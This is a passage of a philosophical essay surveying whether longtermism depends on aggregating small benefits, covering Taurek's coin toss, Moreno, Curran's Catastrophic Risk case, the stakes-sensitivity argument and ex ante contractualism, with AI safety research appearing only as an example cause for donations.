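Strict non-aggregation gives less weight to large numbers. In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno 2022), the philosopher Marina Moreno works out what one demanding version of this view implies about the long term.

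*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek 1977) describes a case in which six people will die without a certain drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, on the grounds that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines David asking, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for David if David dies, and worse for each of the five if they die, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an even chance, and would do the same if there were fifty people in place of the five.

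Moreno's formal rule, taken from Weyma Lübbe's 2015 book on non-aggregation, is that everyone should get the largest chance of rescue compatible with everyone else getting the same chance. Bradley, who attributes the idea to Taurek, calls it the "Equal Greatest Chance" principle. Moreno sees something like it in medical practice. Eurotransplant, which allocates donated organs in several European countries, doesn't move patients who need two organs down the list, even though those organs could save two other people. And under Germany's triage law, a patient who needs the last ventilator for two weeks has the same chance of getting it as two patients who need it for a week each.

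In the gas case, the hospital would toss a coin to decide whether to save the patient or the million. This is much better for the patient, who has no chance under limited aggregation. But the coin helps whichever group is smaller. If a million people were dying in the hospital now and the gas would kill one person in a thousand years, that one person would have an even chance of being saved instead of the million.

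Taurek does allow one basis for favouring the living. He would give David the drug if David were a friend, and most of the people we care about are alive today. But this only permits us to favour people we care about, so it doesn't extend to strangers on another continent.

Some philosophers who accept lotteries would weight them by the number of people in each group. *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (Saunders 2009) lists weighted lotteries, equal lotteries and saving the greater number as the three usual answers to Taurek, and defends weighted lotteries as fair. In Timmermann's version, described in *Save the Five*, each person has an equal chance of being picked, and the winner's whole group is saved. The five then have a 5/6 chance of being saved and David has a 1/6 chance. The hospital's patient would have a chance of about one in a million.

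*Save the Five* also tries to show that Taurek's followers must count numbers after all. Suppose a die roll has decided which one of six people is stranded on a small island and which five are on a big one, but nobody knows who is where. Sending the boat to the big island gives each of the six a 5/6 chance of rescue instead of 1/6. If we should improve someone's chances whenever nobody else loses by it, we should send the boat there for the sake of each of the six, which saves the five. The paper argues that this undermines Taurek's view even in ordinary rescues of strangers.

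Moreno accepts that people who don't know where they will be when a disaster strikes can all agree to a policy of saving the most lives, because it gives each of them the best chance of survival. But Moreno denies that the agreement could include future generations. People alive today already know that they belong to the smaller group, so a policy of helping the larger group is never in their interest.

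An obvious objection to Moreno's view is that 10,000 fatal car crashes are surely worse than one. Moreno can reply that saving additional people is better whenever it takes nothing from anyone else, and that many disasters seem terrible partly because of what they do to each victim. But neither reply makes the 10,000 crashes worse than the one when we have to choose between them, and Moreno concedes that large catastrophes remain a challenge for the view.

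### Where the strongest claims are

Lotteries suit people with equal claims. If the five only need the drug for a broken hand, it would be strange to toss a coin between treating them and saving David's life. Moreno therefore gives stronger claims priority, either outright or through a lottery weighted in their favour. This adds to Taurek's view, which permits saving one person's arm rather than another's life. A non-aggregationist who accepts Moreno's addition looks for the person with the strongest claim rather than the largest group to save.

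According to Moreno, the person with the strongest claim probably lives in the future. A claim's strength depends on how much we could benefit someone and on how badly off they are, and a larger population is likely to contain more extreme cases. Suppose that there will be 10¹⁴ future people, that 8 billion people are alive now, and that each of them is equally likely to have the worst life. The chance that someone alive today has the worst life is then about one in 12,500. The same reasoning applies to the person who could gain the most from our help. The argument uses the number of people only as evidence of where the strongest claim is likely to be, and gives it no moral weight of its own.

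The figure depends on future lives being roughly as varied as lives today. A richer and healthier future might contain nobody as badly off as the worst-off people now, though a single terrible century or institution would be enough to change that. A second, practical difficulty is that even if the worst life ever lived is almost certainly still to come, we don't know whose it will be or what would prevent it. Moreno admits that finding the strongest claims across all of time, and perhaps holding a lottery among them, would be at least as hard as predicting all the consequences of our actions, and the difficulty of such prediction is a standard complaint against utilitarianism.

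If Moreno is right about where the strongest claims are, a non-aggregationist should worry less about how many good lives the future contains and more about how bad the worst ones are. Many people think that raising someone from –10 to 0 matters more than raising someone else from 0 to +10. A full aggregationist can agree and still favour the second kind of benefit if enough people would receive it. A non-aggregationist can't, because no number of claims to be raised from 0 to +10 adds up to a claim as strong as that of the person in agony. Giving priority to the worst-off supports the same conclusion, since it favours raising someone from –20 to –10 over raising someone from –10 to 0.

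Suppose we could either guarantee a trillion additional happy lives or spare a thousand future people a lifetime of torture. The first option may well produce more total happiness. Anyone who compares claims one at a time will spare the thousand, unless they think that missing out on a happy life is as bad for someone as a lifetime of torture. A limited aggregationist will do the same if claims to exist are irrelevant to claims against torture, which is more plausible than their being irrelevant to claims against poverty.

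Heikkinen reaches a similar conclusion from limited aggregation. If only serious claims can compete with those of people in desperate need today, longtermists may have to focus on "suffering risks", the risks of futures with suffering on a terrible scale. This would be a large change, because the main argument for longtermism rests on the number of future people, not on their facing worse harms than we do. It would also revive Mogensen's worry about the procreation asymmetry, since anyone who attends only to the strongest claim needs some further reason to want humanity to continue.

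### How probability brings Moreno back

The argument so far seems to support prioritising the long term, though not the usual long-term priorities, but Moreno withdraws most of it after considering how likely our help is to work. Suppose we can either reduce one person's risk of death by 0.00001 or save another from paraplegia with certainty. Death is worse, but the second person has far more at stake in our decision. Ex ante, a future person we will probably fail to help is like the first person, and someone we can protect from malaria this year is like the second.

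Ex post, it also matters whether people's chances are linked. Moreno compares a ship that might sink with 1,000 people aboard to a disease that threatens 1,000 people separately. In each case, we can improve everyone's chance of survival by 0.001. In two further cases, we can either offer relief from intense pain or relieve one other person's moderate pain for certain.

| What we can do | Expected number helped | Chance of helping at least one |
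| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a ship with 1,000 aboard 0.001 less likely to sink | 1 | 0.1% |
| Give 1,000 patients a separate 0.001 better chance of survival | 1 | About 63% |
| Give one person a 1/100 chance of relief from intense pain | 0.01 | 1% |
| Give each of 100,000 people a separate 1/100 chance of relief | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

Ex ante, the person in moderate pain probably has the strongest claim in both pain cases. Ex post, the large group has a good case against that person, because somebody in it will almost certainly gain more. A non-aggregationist can care about this without adding claims together. The group's size matters because many separate chances make it likely that at least one strong claim will be met.

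Moreno thinks work on extinction or AI alignment is like the ship, since it will affect either all future generations together or none of them. A large population then doesn't raise the chance that we help anybody, and the ex post and ex ante views have the same implication. One might object that some threats, such as climate change, would harm people in different places and at different times before killing everyone. Moreno answers that longtermists can't rely on those harms, because their case for preventing extinction rests mainly on the people who would never exist.

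This doesn't rule out every long-term project. A trust that treated serious illnesses over several centuries would be more like the disease than the ship, if the trust was likely to survive. Moreno tentatively concludes that non-aggregationists should focus on the near and medium term. More people will live in the next few centuries than are alive today, so some of the strongest claims are probably theirs, and we have a reasonable chance of helping them. Efforts to prevent extinction also qualify if they are likely enough to succeed.

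Both arguments for favouring the present therefore depend on more than a limit on adding up people's claims. Lisa's Choice also depends on the benefits being small, while Moreno's argument, like Heikkinen's other case, Sarah's Choice, depends on the chance of providing them being small. The people threatened by the gas would certainly die without our help and certainly survive with it, and the fact that they will live a thousand years from now gives the hospital no reason to put its patient first.

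## Whether enormous stakes can override the limits on adding

Someone who would stop the train in Late Train might still doubt that limits on adding apply at every scale. Many ordinary moral rules seem to give way in an emergency, and a threat to 10¹⁴ future lives looks like an emergency. Greaves and MacAskill base their case for deontic longtermism on this idea.

### From the best option to a duty

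They call it the stakes-sensitivity argument. In the 2021 version of their paper it has two premises:

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, we ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like that.

It follows that we ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. Together with axiological longtermism, this gives us deontic longtermism.

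A side-constraint is a rule against treating people in certain ways, such as torturing them, even to bring about a better outcome. A prerogative is a permission to give your own life and family more weight than they would have from an impartial point of view. The first premise allows that no stakes could justify some acts, and that you may always save your own child. It overrides only minor prerogatives. Greaves and MacAskill note that this is close to Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without giving up anything morally significant.

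To support the first premise, Greaves and MacAskill note that many people reject Kant's view that you should not lie even to save a friend's life, because it ignores how much is at stake. They add that in wartime people plausibly lose their usual freedom to consume luxuries, to live with their families and even to avoid significant risks to their own lives. Thomas Nagel observed that public morality tends to be more consequentialist than private morality, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest that higher stakes are part of the reason.

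The second premise relies on the size of the future, at least on Greaves and MacAskill's main and low estimates, and on the kind of decision they have in mind. Someone in a rich country who switches a donation or a career to long-term causes violates nobody's rights and usually makes a bearable sacrifice. The argument might demand far more of people deciding how much to give in total, but Greaves and MacAskill think that even if morality limits how much we must sacrifice, few people in rich countries are anywhere near the limit. They deny that the argument would excuse atrocities, partly because there is almost always a way to do similar long-term good without committing one.

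The 2019 version of the paper used a simpler principle, that constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high, so that we ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen named this the Stakes Principle, and both he and Heikkinen criticise it. The 2021 premise is more cautious, but it has the same difficulty with aggregation. In Late Train, the bystander loses nothing by pulling the lever or by leaving it alone, and on most views letting someone die breaks no side-constraint. With enough passengers, the total value of their time can be arbitrarily large. The first premise then implies that the bystander should let the man die. The premise makes exceptions for rules about what we may do to people and for permissions to favour ourselves, but a limit on adding is neither, so these exceptions do not cover it.

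### Soldiers and voters

Greaves and MacAskill anticipate the non-aggregationist objection that small expected benefits to individuals have no bearing on what we ought to do, however many people receive them. They think this reasoning would also rule out some clear duties. When a Briton in the Second World War decides whether to fight, or someone decides whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon footprint, no other individual can expect to gain more than a tiny amount from that person's choice. Yet at least some of these people clearly have a duty to act, and Greaves and MacAskill think the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall.

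Heikkinen replies that small benefits can still matter under limited aggregation, because their relevance depends on what they are weighed against. You can have good reason to vote, for example, but if voting meant leaving someone to die, you should save that person instead.

This deals with the voter, who gives up perhaps half an hour. The soldier is a harder case because he may give up his life, and each fellow citizen's tiny expected gain hardly seems relevant when compared with that loss. A limited aggregationist needs another basis for a duty to fight, such as fairness among people who all benefit from the country's defence. Heikkinen similarly suggests that voting might simply be part of a citizen's duty.

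Heikkinen also thinks that the examples raise a separate puzzle about collective harm, in which many acts together do great damage although no single act seems to make a difference. Full aggregationists face that puzzle too, but they have an easier answer when one act has a small chance of making a large difference. Suppose your vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better result would be worth $500 to each of 50 million people. The expected total benefit is $2,500, which seems worth half an hour of your time. Each person's expected share is a tiny fraction of a cent, so anyone who compares claims one at a time has to explain the duty to vote in another way.

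The examples therefore have some force, though perhaps not against someone who would rather help people today. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of the examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, and that a choice between near-term and long-term spending may involve this.

### Ten lives and every broken nail

Heikkinen argues that the Stakes Principle seems so plausible because its supporters tend to have in mind cases like lying to a murderer to save ten people, or killing one person to save thousands. In the first case, the stakes are high, but each of the ten also has a much stronger claim to be saved than the murderer has to hear the truth. In the second, every individual claim is equally strong. (Taurek would not let the numbers decide even the second case, so Heikkinen's point about it works only for people who would.) Neither case shows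 whether a large total could outweigh a stronger individual claim.

Heikkinen therefore imagines that we could prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe, but only by leaving one person to die. There would be so many broken nails that their combined harm is overwhelming. If high stakes were enough, we would have to let the person die. Anti-aggregationists say that we must not, because it matters how the stakes are distributed among people. They deny the Stakes Principle's assumption that enough claims, however small, can add up to a total that overrides everything else. Most of the wartime examples also fit Heikkinen's diagnosis. When a government rations luxuries to keep people alive, those it protects have more at stake than those who go without.

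A full aggregationist could reply that nobody can really imagine that many broken nails, so our reaction to the case is weak evidence. Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue directly, as this reply does, that anti-aggregationist views are mistaken. Appealing to the size of the stakes won't persuade anyone who holds such a view.

Some far-future lives belong with the ten people threatened by the murderer. Each future victim of the underground gas store will certainly die without our help, and losing your life is nothing like breaking a nail. But a limited aggregationist would seal the store without any special principle about high stakes. Such a principle would make a difference only if the individual claims were too weak to add up, as they are when a project makes everybody's life very slightly better. In that case, an anti-aggregationist has no reason to accept the principle.

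It also matters why the stakes are so large. The main estimate of 10²⁴ future people is ten billion times the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, but it makes no one's claim stronger. If each claim is as minor as a broken nail, the larger estimate only adds more minor claims.

Most work on existential risk is harder to classify, because it offers each future person a minute chance of a great benefit. Greaves and MacAskill made this point in 2019, in a passage that Mogensen quotes. Whether such work is more like saving ten lives or preventing broken nails depends on whether a minute chance of a whole life gives a person a serious claim or a trivial one.

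### Whether aggregation is the main obstacle

Mogensen also rejects the Stakes Principle because of Scanlon's Transmitter Room, a case about aggregation. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should free him no matter how many viewers are watching.

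But Mogensen doesn't think such cases are central to the dispute over deontic longtermism. He says aggregation is "not where the action is", partly because of the non-identity problem. If our acts change who will exist, they may not benefit future people, so there may be no small benefits to weigh against large ones.

His other reason concerns statistical lives, the lives that an act will predictably save though nobody can say in advance whose they are. Suppose we can either save one patient dying of a disease or vaccinate the whole population against it. The vaccine only slightly lowers each person's risk, but it would save millions of lives. If small reductions in risk could never outweigh a certain rescue, we would have to save the patient even if the vaccine would save trillions. Mogensen thinks nobody should take that view seriously. He concludes that the non-identity problem is the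 central issue.

Heikkinen disagrees and thinks that longtermists have underestimated the problem of aggregation. Mogensen's point about statistical lives affects cases where the benefits to future people are large but very unlikely, not Lisa's Choice, where they are small but reliable. In the cases it does affect, Heikkinen follows the philosopher Johann Frick and concedes that the strongest individual claim is only part of what makes an act right or wrong, so a large enough number of statistical lives can outweigh it. To keep the verdict in favour of helping people today, Heikkinen then has to stipulate that the long-term project does more expected good, but not overwhelmingly more.

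Longtermists will argue that the stakes are large enough to override the limits on adding. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, money spent on AI safety does 4,000 times as much expected good as money spent on bednets. But anyone who lets a large enough total override the limits has accepted the appeal to high stakes again, and has to say how large the total must be.

Heikkinen might do better to question how far the vaccination case generalises. The vaccine will almost certainly save a great many people, although we can't say whom, whereas a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million will almost certainly save nobody. We can therefore accept that statistical lives count and still deny that a tiny chance of saving everyone counts for just as much.

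### The philanthropist who has no duty

If the stakes-sensitivity argument fails, and nobody has a duty to do what is best for the far future, a longtermist can still fall back on the axiological claim. Many philanthropists want to do as much good as they can, without asking whether morality requires it. If axiological longtermism is true, they can do the most good by choosing what is best for the far future.

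*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this thought in reply to the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who holds that we must help others often enough but have latitude in how we do it. The essay describes someone who could press a button to send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person, without sacrificing anything, but who declines because this would not advance music. That seems indecent. If a second button would support the arts, some people may think it permissible to press that one instead, but surely not if the first button would prevent a genocide. The essay adds that good people aim higher than the minimum required of them, so the best option should guide them whether or not we call it a duty.

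This argument against Unruh has some appeal, but the examples don't test a limit on adding, because each victim of the genocide has far more to lose than anyone who would enjoy the art. Moreno considers a philanthropist who has already met every obligation to family, friends and anyone owed a favour. Longtermists would say that the philanthropist should then choose a cause based on the far future. Moreno doubts even this, because so many strangers alive today are in dire need.

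Heikkinen replies to the fallback that most anti-aggregationists think the bystander in Late Train *must* pull the lever, so letting the train run on is wrong even if it is best. If people in need today have stronger claims than any future person, funding the long-term project could be wrong in the same way. Axiological longtermism might then be true and still give a philanthropist no guidance. Curran agrees that doubts about aggregation threaten the permission to pursue long-term projects as well as the duty to pursue them.

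This reply needs the verdict that we must rescue Jones, which is stronger than what the case against the Stakes Principle needs. Mogensen points out that to refute the principle, we only need to show that we *may* rescue him, however many people are watching. But if we may also leave him there for the viewers' sake, a philanthropist may do what is best. Mogensen's own view of the far future is permissive in this way. Southan, in *Summary*, a short guide to Mogensen's paper, says that the value of the far future might even justify neglecting some of our duties to people alive now, although it never requires us to. But a deontic anti-aggregationist who thinks that the delays in Late Train can't justify letting the man die will say the same of very weak future claims.

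The long-term project is harder to condemn when donors are free to keep their money. If you may spend $4,000 on a holiday and leave a child to die of malaria, it seems you may also spend the money on preventing extinction. One reply is that you may take the holiday only because giving it up would be a sacrifice. Once you have decided to give the money away, as philanthropists usually have, you no longer have that excuse, and the child has the strongest remaining claim to it. Similarly, you may not have to run into a burning house, but if you do go in, you may not step over a child to save a case of wine.

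In the comments below the essay, its author raises a different problem for people who limit adding only when deciding what we ought to do. Suppose the outcome is better if the man dies and the passengers arrive on time. Then it seems that the bystander ought to pull the lever and also hope that it jams, which is strange. An anti-aggregationist can answer that the bystander should also hope for the man's rescue. But someone who prefers the rescue, all things considered, may find it hard to maintain that it is the worse outcome.

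### If the limit applies to value itself

Axiological anti-aggregationists hold that no number of late passengers is as bad as one death, so the stakes in Late Train never become very high, and the bystander does what is best by saving the man. The first premise of the stakes-sensitivity argument could then be true without helping longtermists, because small benefits to future people would not add up to a total that could outweigh a death. The fallback would fail too, since a philanthropist who wanted to do the most good would save a life now rather than provide any number of trivial benefits later.

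Mogensen uses a well-known spectrum argument against this view. Relieving a large group of people whose pain is only slightly less intense than Jones's would be better than relieving Jones alone. Relieving a much larger group whose pain is slightly milder again would be better still. If we go on like this, we eventually reach a huge group of people who would merely miss the end of a football match. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), it is better to spare the viewers than to rescue Jones.

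It might seem that the same steps would show that we *ought* to leave Jones where he is. Mogensen thinks not, because what we ought to do in a choice between two options is not transitive. He takes an example from Frick and Frances Kamm:

- You ought to divert a train from five people towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill the five.
- You ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone into its path, which would stop the train but leave that person with a life barely worth living.
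- It is not true that you ought to divert the train towards one person and kill them, rather than push that same person into its path and leave them badly injured. Pushing is better for them and worse for nobody.

Heikkinen is inclined to think that axiological anti-aggregationism is mistaken. Curran sets it aside, partly because it seems implausible, but expects much of the case against longtermism to carry over to it. Wilkinson's impossibility results are also relevant to axiological anti-aggregationism, since Wilkinson treats longtermism as a claim about value. Someone who applies the limit on adding only to what we ought to do, not to how good outcomes are, avoids the spectrum argument but has to accept that saving the man on the track may make the world worse.

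## How small probabilities weaken each person's claim

Anti-aggregationists who measure claims ex ante think that a minute chance of a great benefit gives a person hardly any claim at all. They multiply:

*claim strength = change in probability × size of the harm*

If death counts for 100, a treatment that cuts your risk of dying from 30% to 10% gives you a claim of 20.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, gives an example called Dose Distribution. Bernard will almost certainly die of a disease unless he gets all five available doses of a medicine. Without the medicine, exactly one of five other people will develop the same disease, but nobody knows which. One dose each would protect them all. Bernard's claim has a strength of almost 100, while each of the others has a claim of only 20 because their chance of developing the disease is one in five. Either option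 saves about one life, so a full aggregationist has little reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who compares claims one at a time gives Bernard the medicine because his claim is the strongest.

### Ten patients and a hundred million people

Curran's main case, Catastrophic Risk, has the same structure with far smaller probabilities. A philanthropist named Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it, or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and Arthur's donation would halve that risk to one in two million.

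| | Ten patients | 100 million people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in each person's risk of death | Almost 1 | 0.0000005 |
| Strength of each claim | Almost 100 | 0.00005 |
| Sum of the claims | Almost 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected lives saved | Almost 10 | 50 |

Full aggregationists compare the sums and fund the research. Non-aggregationists compare one patient with one inhabitant, find that the patient's claim is about two million times as strong, and conclude that Arthur must fund the treatment. They would say the same if the country had a trillion inhabitants. Limited aggregationists have to decide whether a claim of 0.00005 is relevant to a claim of 100. If it is, they fund the research, because the inhabitants' claims add up to 5,000 and the patients' to 1,000. If it isn't, they disregard all 100 million claims and fund the treatment.

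Although everyone in the case is alive today, Curran uses it as a model for long-term projects because we have so little control over the far future that we can usually improve each person's prospects only slightly. The catastrophe would strike everyone or no one, but this doesn't affect their claims, since each person's risk would be the same if it could strike some and spare others.

One objection is that Arthur reduces a risk that was already tiny, whereas some risks that worry longtermists may be large. Curran replies that the claims are weak because Arthur changes the risk so little. Lowering a risk from 20% to 19.99995% would also give each person a claim of 0.00005. Curran allows that a high starting risk might matter in another way, because it leaves people worse off in expectation and we may owe extra help to the badly off. But the extra weight would have to be huge, since multiplying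 each claim by a thousand only brings it to 0.05.

### Whether a tiny risk of death is like a sore throat

Curran thinks the 100 million claims are irrelevant, partly for the same reasons as the delays in Late Train. Nobody in Arthur's country experiences the sum of 100 million small changes in risk. It also seems disrespectful to tell a dying patient that the money was spent on making each of many strangers 0.00005% safer.

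Curran's other argument turns Voorhoeve's idea about self-concern into the Sacrifice Test. Under this test, a harm is relevant to another harm only if you may avoid suffering it yourself by letting someone else suffer the other. For example, you may presumably let someone else die to avoid quadriplegia, but not to avoid a sore throat, so a sore throat isn't relevant to death.

To apply the test to risk, Curran describes Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child across the road who is choking. Nobody else is there to help, and the child will probably die if he does nothing. The road looks clear, but drivers can't see far along it, so he runs a very small risk of being hit and killed if he crosses. Most people would say he has to cross. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test when someone else faces a large one, and Arthur should disregard the 100 million claims.

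Some people react differently to more abstract cases, such as having to enter a lottery with a tiny chance of death to stop someone choking. Curran isn't sure of sharing that reaction, and would in any case give more weight to how people think about everyday risks, especially if we want a usable theory.

A more serious worry is that the test is applied to one rescuer at a time. Suppose that ten children will die unless 100 million people each cross a road, at a five in ten million risk of death. Harry should accept that sort of risk, but about fifty of the people crossing would die, and it is hard to believe that all 100 million ought to cross. By contrast, an anti-aggregationist will ask 100 million people to put up with sore throats to save ten lives, so tiny risks of death seem to add up in a way that tiny harms do not. Curran can reply that this worry relies on the deaths that will result,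 which someone who measures claims ex ante has agreed to leave out. That is a fair defence of the ex ante rule, but it makes the choice of rule very important.

### Cash transfers and bednets

Heikkinen reaches a similar verdict about a more realistic donation. Sarah has a million dollars and wants to improve the world as much as she can. She can give it to GiveDirectly, which would hand out cash to about a thousand extremely poor households in Uganda, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was doing fundamental research on AI when Heikkinen wrote. Escaping extreme poverty and living in a world with safe AI are both major benefits, but the households will certainly get their money, while the research has a tiny chance of securing safe AI for a vast number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible anti-aggregationist views favour GiveDirectly.

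This may also explain why many people are uneasy about staking everything on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Effective altruists have tended to treat that unease as a problem for decision theory. Heikkinen suggests that some of it is moral, because such bets neglect people we could be certain of helping.

The most detailed case for malaria prevention is a Rethink Priorities post by the philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator. They start with harms that are certain unless we intervene, and argue that contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones. They then extend this to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can either remove Amy's risk, which saves half a life in expectation, or remove the risk to the other 200, which saves two. Amy's claim has a strength of 50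 and each of the others' claims has a strength of 1, so Fischer and his collaborator think Amy's claim probably wins. They don't think the larger risk always wins, though, and would help 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance of dying rather than one person with a 50% chance.

The argument also requires that bednets be like helping Amy. A donor to a bednet charity in effect chooses recipients at random from a large population, so even bednets may not reduce each person's risk by much. But the post argues that efforts to prevent extinction do far less for any one person. It cites Toby Ord's estimates of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction from an asteroid and a one-in-30 risk from the worst human-made threat other than AI, and a common assumption that our efforts might reduce such risks by one part in 10,000. Multiplied together, these figures imply that each person's chance of survival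 rises by at most one in 300,000. According to the post, work on AI could still beat bednets if the risk to people alive today is high enough and we can reduce it by enough.

A small change in probability can still produce a strong claim if the harm is bad enough. Suppose we can either cut one person's risk of 50 years of torture followed by death from 0.02% to 0.01%, or cut another's risk of dying now from 20% to 10%. The second change is a thousand times larger, so the first person has the stronger claim only if their fate would be more than a thousand times as bad. Rethink Priorities finds it plausible that the first person does have the stronger claim. This might seem to favour work on suffering risks over bednets, but Rethink Priorities replies that the probability of such a fate is likely to be very low, and that contractualists could ignore a low enough probability even when multiplying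 it by the harm gives the stronger claim. This reply has some appeal, because it would be hard to tell a child with no bednet that we preferred to make a marginal difference to the chance of future torture by an AI. But it abandons the rule of multiplying harm by probability. If we can ignore the result whenever it would be hard to justify to the person who loses out, we could ignore it in other cases too, including ones where it favours the child.

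### Why measure claims before the outcome is known?

Heikkinen defends the ex ante rule with an argument by Johann Frick. Rüger (2018) explains this argument at length in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* before rejecting it. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them all one of three vaccines. On Rüger's illustrative scale, full health counts for 10, life with one paralysed leg for 8 and death for 0.

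| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths | Greatest expected loss to any child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% risk of death | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1,000 children with a known genetic trait die | 1,000 | 10 |

About the same number of children die under Vaccines 2 and 3, but Vaccine 3 seems much harder to justify because we would choose it knowing that these particular children had no chance of surviving. The ex ante rule explains this difference, which is hard to see if we consider only the number of deaths.

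Frick then compares Vaccines 1 and 2. Vaccine 2 will almost certainly kill somebody, and dying is worse than losing the use of a leg, so ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1. But suppose Ann were the only child at risk. Anyone who cared about her would choose Vaccine 2, which gives her an expected wellbeing of 9.99 instead of 8. The same is true of every other child, so we could tell any of them, even one who was about to die, that we had done what was best for them as far as we knew. Frick concludes that if one option is better in expectation for everybody, we should choose it (the ex ante Pareto principle).

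Rüger finds this argument seductive but thinks contractualists should resist it, because an option can be in everyone's expected interest merely because nobody knows who will lose. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he fires at the one box with ordinary glass or at the other 25. The person in the ordinary box will die if he fires at it. The other boxes have thick glass that will stop the bullets but shatter, permanently disfiguring the people inside and lowering their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, so that you can't see who is in which, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Under the ex ante rule, you should then let him kill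 whoever is in the ordinary box.

That verdict depends on how many people are behind thick glass. With fewer than 20, the rule would favour sparing the person in the ordinary box, and with more than 20 it favours the killing. A full aggregationist would draw the line at the same point, since 20 losses of 0.5 add up to one loss of 10. Frick describes this sort of reasoning as counting the numbers without aggregating, but Rüger thinks it is just what contractualists were trying to avoid.

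Arthur's choice can change in the same way. Suppose he has to decide a year earlier, when he knows only that ten of the 100 million will fall ill. Paying for their future treatment would lower each person's risk of death by one in ten million, while the research would lower it by five in ten million, so everyone has a stronger claim to the research. Once the ten receive their diagnoses, the ex ante rule favours the treatment, although neither option has become more effective. Longtermists can't use this reversal to persuade people alive today, though. As Moreno points out about policies of saving the greater number, the living already know that they don't belong to a future generation.

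### One patient against a million strangers

The main objection to the ex ante rule also concerns what we know about the people we could help. Suppose we can save either one patient whose name we know or a million people whom a computer will pick at random from the world's eight billion. Choosing the million will certainly save a million people who would otherwise have died. But each of the eight billion has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being saved, and so has a claim of 0.0125 against the patient's 100. Anyone who compares these claims one at a time must save the patient.

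In the comments on the Rethink Priorities post, Jakob Lohmar, who was writing a paper on the subject, calls this argument about as close to a knock-down argument as we get. It applies even if the patient would only lose a finger. If that loss counts for 1, the patient's claim is 80 times as strong as anyone's claim in the lottery.

Limited aggregationists could save the million if a 1 in 8,000 chance of survival is relevant to certain death, because the eight billion claims would together outweigh the patient's. But the computer could pick its million from a larger group. With 10¹⁴ people to choose from, each would have a one-in-100-million chance, which is much smaller than the chance Arthur offers each person in Catastrophic Risk. Someone who accepts Curran's reasoning about that case would have to let the million die.

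The same difficulty arises with bednets. Another commenter imagines that Mary will die of a rare disease unless we spend $1 billion on a cure, or about $3 per American. The same money would buy bednets that save a great many children, but each net might lower a child's risk of death by only about 0.3 percentage points, and the commenter thinks the average would be even lower. The ex ante rule therefore seems to favour saving Mary. A third commenter suggests that claims to avoid death could always be relevant to each other, however small the probabilities, and Fischer welcomes the appeal to relevance.

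That would preserve the case for bednets, but it would also make the 100 million claims in Catastrophic Risk relevant, and Arthur would have to fund the AI research. To support bednets while rejecting the AI research, Fischer needs a cutoff between a 0.3% change in risk and a 0.00005% change. The Sacrifice Test might supply one. You may well be allowed to refuse a one-in-300 risk of death to save a stranger, whereas Harry has to accept his much smaller risk. But few donors will have thought that the case for bednets depended on this distinction.

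The rule even seems to discourage looking for better ways to help. Suppose we plan to help A but could first investigate B and C, after which each of the three would have an equal chance of being the one we help. This would lower A's chance by 67 percentage points and raise B's and C's by only 33 each, so A has the strongest claim and we shouldn't investigate. But the rule permits us to reach the same equal chances by investigating B and C one at a time. Investigating B would lower A's chance by 50 points and raise B's by 50, so their claims tie. Investigating C next would lower A's and B's chances by 17 points each and raise C's by 33, so C has the strongest claim.

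### Frick's reply

Frick acknowledges this problem with the rule and discusses it using a case about miners. Jones is trapped in a mineshaft and will die unless we mount an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other workers, lowering each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Rescuing Jones means giving up two expected lives, but his claim has a strength of 100 and each of the other workers' claims has a strength of 2. Frick would rescue him. But he admits that the theory "goes too far" when there are 1,000 other workers and rescuing Jones means giving up 20 expected lives.

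Frick's solution is pluralism, which Heikkinen also adopts. On this view, we should consider the effect on people's wellbeing in general as well as the strongest individual claim, so a much greater loss of life can outweigh Jones's claim.

Rüger objects that this is ad hoc. Ex post contractualists could make the same move to avoid paralysing a million children, so it gives no reason to prefer Frick's theory to theirs. And if contractualists can appeal to total wellbeing whenever their theory gives the wrong answer, it is unclear what the theory adds. Pluralism doesn't help with the opaque boxes either, because total wellbeing is also higher if the villain kills the person behind ordinary glass.

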